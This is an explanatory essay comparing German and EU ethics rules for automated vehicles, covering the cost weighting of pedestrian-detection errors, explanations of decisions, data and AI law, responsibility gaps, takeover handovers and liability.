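The software estimates the probability that each part of an image shows a road, a person or something else. It normally picks the most probable label, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. But mistaking a person for the road can kill someone, while the opposite mistake causes unnecessary braking. The software could instead give each kind of mistake a penalty and pick the label with the lowest expected penalty.

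Suppose part of an image has a 90 per cent probability of being road and a 10 per cent probability of being a person. If braking for nothing costs 1 and overlooking a person costs *k*, the expected costs are:

- label it "road": 0.1 × *k*
- label it "person": 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The software should choose "person" if *k* is greater than 9. Someone has to set *k*, and using the most probable label is the same as setting it to 1.

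The researchers asked the public to set these costs in an online survey and collected 5,045 proposals between June 2019 and November 2020. They applied the answers to recognition software and tested it on images of street scenes. Within a car's braking distance at 50 km/h, the software missed 745 people with the standard method, 534 with the costs chosen by participants who answered as passengers, and 607 with the costs chosen by those who answered as people outside the car. Within the braking distance at 30 km/h, it missed 90 people with the standard method and 77 with the passengers' costs.

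The improvement came with more false alarms. With the passengers' costs, the share of the area labelled as human that was actually human fell by 3.2 percentage points. The test covered only camera software, whereas a real vehicle may also have radar and laser sensors that detect what the camera misses. Participants found the survey challenging on average, so their answers are a weak guide to which costs are right.

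Chan and colleagues found that neither the German nor the EU experts explicitly addressed this choice. They criticised Rule 5 for asking vehicles to pose "as little risk as possible" to vulnerable road users, because software that never overlooked anyone would brake so often that it would be unusable. They thought general cost settings were compatible with Rule 9 if those settings reduced injuries overall.

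However, the German commission defended such programming provided it lowers the risk to everyone equally. The study put all people in one category, so it cannot show whether children or wheelchair users benefited as much as other people. An audit under Recommendation 12 would have to count overlooked people separately for each group.

### Explaining decisions to the people affected

Rule 12 entitles the public to information about new technologies and their use. The German commission wanted transparent public guidance on how to program automated vehicles, reviewed by an independent expert body. Under Rule 20, schools and other educators should teach the proper use of automated systems as part of general digital education, and driving lessons and tests should cover it too. Neither rule entitles individuals to an explanation of why a vehicle or its operator treated them in a certain way.

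Recommendation 14 calls for explaining decisions to individuals, particularly those harmed by them. The EU group favoured counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. They can be useful even when nobody can trace the software's internal reasoning.

Suppose a robotaxi company refuses ride requests that score 60 points or more. Its software adds 30 points for a pick-up after midnight, 40 for a district with many reports of damaged vehicles and 20 for a new account. A long-standing customer orders a ride at 1 a.m. from such a district:

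| Request | Points | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The actual request | 70 | Refused |
| The same request at 11 p.m. | 40 | Accepted |
| The same request from another district | 30 | Accepted |

The company could truthfully say that it would have accepted the ride before midnight, or that it would have accepted it from another district. Only the second explanation points to possible discrimination, and the company would probably prefer to give the first. Bonnefon and colleagues called counterfactual explanations "safe and easy", but these explanations work as a safeguard only if companies cannot pick the one that suits them.

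Explaining how software interprets a camera image is harder. If the software mistakes a cyclist for a signpost, the smallest change to the image that corrects the error may be a slight alteration to thousands of pixels, which would mean nothing to the cyclist. A useful explanation has to mention something people recognise, such as poor light or a missing reflector, and engineers have to check that it caused the error.

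Individual explanations also reveal little about wider patterns, because a customer who is refused a ride does not learn how the company treats the neighbours. The independent review in Rule 12 and the audits in Recommendation 12 are better suited to finding such patterns. *AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), whose first author sat on the German commission, includes a right to explanation among the fundamental rights relevant to automated driving and suggests that audits and logging could help fulfil it. This falls short of Recommendation 14, because an audit can be done without telling the refused customer anything.

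The EU group expected that many people would struggle even with carefully written explanations. Its Recommendation 15 asks governments and educational institutions to teach people about data, algorithms and AI so that they can question a service, negotiate its terms or decline to use it. Germany's Rule 20 is more about using the vehicle properly, so a driver could pass a test on automated driving without learning how to challenge a refused ride.

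### What the law now requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already covers much of Recommendation 7. Companies need a legal basis for processing personal data, must not collect more than their purpose requires and may not force people to consent. Consent is only one legal basis. If another applies, a robotaxi company may film the woman at the clinic without asking her, although it must still inform her. In March 2021, the European Data Protection Board adopted guidelines on connected vehicles with examples of high-risk processing and the steps companies should take, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Expert Group Issues Connected and Automated Vehicle Privacy Recommendations*.

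Germany's Road Traffic Act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz as *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909) and last amended in May 2026, has separate rules for driverless vehicles. The vehicle's keeper must store 13 kinds of data, including its position, its speed and the weather. The data protection association BvD (2021) warned that the draft provision did not specify when to store the data, which would allow continuous storage and detailed profiles of people's movements. The Act now lists four occasions for storage: interventions by the vehicle's human supervisor, conflicts such as crashes and near-crashes, unplanned lane changes or swerves, and operating faults.

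Manufacturers must explain the privacy settings in plain language and let the keeper choose how the vehicle stores and transmits data. This follows Rule 15 only in part. The provision gives no control to passers-by, or to passengers in a robotaxi, whose keeper is normally the company that operates it. However, people involved in a crash can demand the stored data they need for legal claims.

The Act also allows the Federal Motor Transport Authority to collect the data for safety monitoring. The authority may pass non-personal data to universities, research institutes and public bodies for purposes such as accident research. Rival manufacturers are not among the permitted recipients, so this falls short of the open data in Recommendation 13. A statement on the draft published by the Bundestag favoured a neutral trustee that would store the data, anonymise them and pass them on, which would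 have been closer to Rule 18.

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, as CMS's *Vehicle data in the era of the Data Act* (2025) reports. It gives users of connected products the right to access the data these products generate and share them with companies of their choice. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) applies this right to speed, location and raw images from cameras and laser sensors. The guidance excludes information that a manufacturer derives with complex software, such as object classifications, predicted movements and driving scores, and data that the vehicle deletes immediately after processing, before anyone can access them.

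The Data Act strengthens users' control over data but does less for explanations. A user may be able to obtain an image of a cyclist without learning that the software took the cyclist for a signpost. The Act's right of access also excludes driving scores, the sort of inference that worried the EU group in Recommendation 8. The right to share raw images could even spread footage of passers-by more widely, although the GDPR still applies.

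The EU's AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies only a few of its articles to high-risk AI in vehicles and other products with their own approval rules. The original wording, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, was similarly narrow. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

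The Act influences vehicles mainly through Article 109, which still appears in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 109* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* explains that the article concerns the detailed vehicle rules the Commission adopts for AI safety components. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" in these rules. The requirements cover matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight, but the Commission can decide how to adapt them to vehicles.

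Article 109 does not extend these requirements to software that only sets fares or assigns rides, because that software is not a safety component. The 2026 amendments also set safeguards for using sensitive data to detect bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they do not require anyone to look for bias. The amendments therefore do not make the audits in Recommendation 12 compulsory.

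## Responsibility before and after a crash

After an ordinary crash, police and insurers start with the drivers. If software was driving, they may also have to examine the carmaker, the software supplier, the mapmaker and the authority that approved the vehicle, and each can blame the others. There is a responsibility gap if nobody has to explain the crash, accept blame or pay for the damage. The German rules address this mainly by settling who controls the vehicle and who is liable. The EU report adds duties that apply long before a crash.

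### Control and liability in the German rules

Germany's Rule 10 shifts accountability from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators of automated systems, and to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving listed the parties who might be responsible, including drivers, keepers, garages, component suppliers, network operators and public road authorities. It held manufacturers responsible for the safety data their vehicles use, even when the data come from another company. A mapmaker would therefore have to guarantee that its maps meet the manufacturer's quality standard.

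Rule 11 applies the ordinary principles of product liability to damage caused by an active driving system. It therefore requires manufacturers or operators to keep observing systems they have already delivered, and to improve them where possible and reasonable. The commission also suggested a safety check that would make automated driving unavailable if a critical update was missing.

Three further rules deal with the moment when control changes hands:

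- **Rule 16:** it must be clear at all times who is in control, and the vehicle must store a record of this, especially of handovers.
- **Rule 17:** the need for an abrupt handover to the driver must be "virtually obviated".
- **Rule 19:** in an emergency, the vehicle must reach a "safe condition" without human help.

The German commission reasoned that drivers who might have to take the wheel at any moment would gain nothing from automation. It wanted a transition period before each handover to the driver. If there was no time for one, the vehicle would keep control until it reached a safe condition.

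### The airbag comparison

The commission classed any killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as a wrong, so it had to say whether manufacturers are liable for every such case. It reasoned that if an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every reasonable precaution. It applied the same rule to collision-avoidance software. The commission could therefore refuse to treat harm to any victim as acceptable without making automated vehicles too risky for manufacturers to sell.

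The comparison fits negligence better than product liability, which Rule 11 relies on. In a product liability claim, the victim has to show that the product was defective, not that the manufacturer was careless. If one airbag in a million leaves the factory with a faulty igniter and kills a driver, the manufacturer can be liable however good its quality control was. The commission's test works better for design choices, where German courts ask whether a safer design was possible and reasonable. If a careful manufacturer is not liable, someone else has to compensate the victim.

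### Five forms of responsibility

The German commission used a single definition of responsibility, which covered accounting for decisions, assuming liability and accepting legal consequences. Bonnefon and colleagues treated these as separate forms of responsibility and added two that concern the future, obligation and virtue.

| Form | What it asks of people | How a gap arises | Recommendation |
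| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obligation | Know in advance who must do what | The technology is new and nobody has assigned the duty | 16: agree on a shared map of duties |
| Virtue | Be able and willing to do it | People lack the skills, or fear for their jobs if they raise concerns | 17: build a culture of responsibility |
| Accountability | Explain what happened and their own part in it | There is no forum in which anyone has to answer | 18: create such forums and prepare people for them |
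| Culpability | Accept blame or punishment for an avoidable mistake | It is unclear who was at fault, or nobody could have prevented the harm | 19: set fair criteria for blame |
| Liability | Compensate victims | The law is incomplete, or companies exploit loopholes | 20: create fair liability and insurance rules |

An insurer may pay a victim within a month even if nobody ever explains why the car failed to brake. The EU group warned against letting companies use insurance, or a manufacturer's promise to pay, to avoid preventing crashes, explaining them or accepting blame.

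For this reason, the group separated the duty to explain from blame and compensation. An engineer can explain why the software misread a bend without being at fault, and investigators need that explanation to prevent the next crash. People who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet, so the separation could make explanations more candid. But this will only work if what engineers tell investigators can't be used to prosecute them, and the EU report does not say how to arrange this.

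Explanations are difficult because the algorithms are opaque and because many people and organizations are involved. In the group's example, a driver uses one company's system, which includes digital components from a second company, machine learning from a third and data from other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

Recommendation 18 acknowledges that nobody can trace everything a vehicle does to one person's action, but says the vehicle's behaviour should be explainable through the choices of at least one person in the chain of design, control and use. Under Recommendation 19, at least one person in that chain, and ideally more, should also have enough power, knowledge and moral awareness to be fairly blamed. Otherwise, a company could divide the work so finely that nobody knew enough to prevent a crash or answer for it. The group thought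 an organisation should not deploy a technology its staff cannot cope with.

Appointing such a person is risky because a company could give a junior employee the title without the power, then blame that employee after a crash. Santoni de Sio calls people in this position "culpable by design". The EU group opposed both scapegoating and impunity. It thought impunity could encourage scapegoating, because people may look for someone to punish when they see nobody answer for an avoidable death. Its examples of scapegoats were drivers blamed for a crash after a split-second handover and developers blamed for their employer's decisions.

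### Two seconds before a bend

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h while its driver lawfully reads an email. The system returns control two seconds before a bend, leaving the driver about 56 metres to look up, understand the situation and steer. The car leaves the road and injures a pedestrian.

A 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, cited in the EU report, suggests that the driver had almost no chance. The automation suddenly failed just before a curve, leaving participants two seconds to react, and none kept the car on the road. In other simulator studies, professional lorry drivers responded well to handovers, but they received timely requests in non-critical situations and had to signal that they were ready.

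The log required by Rule 16 might show that the system released control two seconds before the car left the road. An insurer could use the log to blame the driver, since it shows that the driver was in control at the time of the crash. Under Rule 17, however, the same entries are evidence against the manufacturer, because they prove an abrupt handover that its engineers should have designed the system to avoid.

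Under Rule 19, the car should have braked instead. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, stops a car from 100 km/h in about 48 metres, so the car could have stopped before the bend. On a wet road, at 5 metres per second squared, it would have reached the bend at about 53 km/h. Both figures hold only if whatever caused the handover had not disabled the brakes.

The log does not show why the system gave up control, whether tests had revealed the problem or who decided that two seconds were enough. Recommendation 18 would require someone at the manufacturer to explain that decision. Under Recommendation 19, the driver is not to blame because they had no fair opportunity to prevent the crash. An engineer who warned against the design is not to blame either, but a manager who knew about the simulator results and approved it anyway may be. Recommendation 20 allows the pedestrian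 to receive compensation before blame is settled.

The driver's position would be worse if they had been sitting in the back seat while the system signalled for ten seconds that they should take over. Under Recommendation 2, users bear some responsibility for obvious misuse, provided they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to use the system safely. Manufacturers should still design for misuse, tiredness and inattention.

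The two documents agree that drivers need enough time to take over and that a sudden handover is a design failure. The EU group said sudden requests should "always be avoided", while the German wording allows rare exceptions. Germany's Rule 19 is still more useful to an engineer than the EU's Recommendation 2, because only Rule 19 specifies what the vehicle must do when time runs out.

### Does a culture of responsibility add anything?

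The EU group argued that people may know their duties and still fail to carry them out. In Recommendation 17, it therefore asked manufacturers to reward employees who take responsibility, and governments to fund research centres where engineers, lawyers and philosophers develop good practice together. The group also said that driver training and licensing should prepare people for their new tasks. Recommendation 16 adds ethics courses and professional accreditation for developers. The group's models are aviation's culture of safety and medicine's culture of care.

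Such a culture is hard to enforce. A victim can sue over a defective car but not over an engineering department's culture, and a company can publish a code of values without changing anything. The EU group largely conceded this, writing that cultural change "cannot be simply legislated" and that laws help, but education, habits and professional identity also shape what people do. This explains why law may not be enough, but it does not show that promoting a culture works.

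The handover case gives a better argument. Suppose an engineer learns from simulator tests, before the car goes on sale, that drivers cannot take back control within two seconds. A redesign would cost €20 million, and the company expects to pay €5 million in compensation if it changes nothing. Liability then gives the company little reason to redesign the car, and no victim yet exists to sue. The engineer might prevent the crash if she can delay the launch without losing her job.

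There is less evidence from real companies. Santoni de Sio recounts that after the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the company's inadequate safety culture. Investigators can evidently recognise a poor culture after a death, but that is easier than creating a good one beforehand. He recommends civil aviation as a model, but also cites the Boeing 737 Max accidents as a likely case of responsibility gaps. He credits aviation's safety to technical, organisational, psychological and legal measures together, so we can learn little from its record about the effect of culture alone.

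Lawmakers could make parts of Recommendation 17 enforceable, for example by requiring manufacturers to record employees' safety objections and the reasons for overruling them. Investigators could then find out who approved the two-second handover and what they knew, neither of which the control log records.

### What the law now provides

For Level 3 cars, Germany's Road Traffic Act requires drivers to take back control when the system asks. They must also do so when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold, according to the legal publisher Haufe's copy of the Act. The system must give drivers enough time to take over, and the vehicle must record takeover requests and changes of control. These provisions match the German ethics commission's Rules 16 and 17, but the law that introduced them dates from 16 June 2017, four days before the commission presented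 its rules.

*Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, gives the usual warning time as a few seconds. That may be little more than the two seconds in the simulator study. The problem has become less pressing for new cars, because Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their approved Level 3 systems, citing high costs and low demand.

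The 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving created the role of technical supervisor for driverless vehicles in approved areas. The supervisor must be a natural person, according to the official text on Gesetze im Internet, the government's online collection of laws. Kriebitz and colleagues explain that the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and approve certain manoeuvres remotely. The Act also puts Rule 19 into law by requiring that the vehicle be able to stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights, either by itself or on the supervisor's command.

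The supervisor resembles the informed person in Recommendation 19, but it will not always be fair to blame the supervisor. The vehicle drives without constant supervision, so the supervisor may first learn of a problem when the vehicle sends a request for a decision. If one supervisor had to answer requests from 30 vehicles within seconds, they would face the same problem as a driver given two seconds to take over. The vehicle's ability to stop by itself reduces this danger.

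German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries caused by operating it, without proof that the keeper or the supervisor was at fault. The keeper's compulsory insurance covers the claim. The 2021 bill published by the Deutscher Bundestag assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of driverless vehicles in the foreseeable future, so victims would normally claim from a company.

Parliament's research service concluded that the keeper's liability fully protects accident victims. That is true for the walker in the handover case, but the driver generally cannot claim under it for his or her own injuries and would have to pursue the manufacturer. The research service also found that the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers remains unsettled. In practice, the shift in Rule 10 therefore depends partly on whether the keeper's insurer can recover its money from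 the manufacturer.

The new Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), should make such claims easier. It counts software as a product, and according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers. A manufacturer can also be liable if a product becomes defective because the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary safety update. This puts Rule 11's duty to look after vehicles already sold on a firmer legal basis. The Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while cars sold earlier stay under the old rules. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected a one-day error in the original date.

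Germany's government submitted its transposition bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), to parliament in early 2026. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reports that the bill had its first reading on 4 March and is planned to take effect on 9 December. The legal affairs committee held a public hearing on 13 April. BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the medical technology association, lists the main changes: manufacturers must disclose evidence, legal presumptions help claimants, and liability has no upper limit. In the handover case, disclosure could give the injured driver the test results that are missing from the log. But manufacturers must disclose evidence only in a compensation claim, so this requirement covers just part of the duty to explain in Recommendation 18.

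In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. Negligence claims, such as those against a careless robotaxi operator, therefore still depend on each country's rules of proof. This matters less in Germany, where crash victims can claim from the vehicle's keeper without proving fault.
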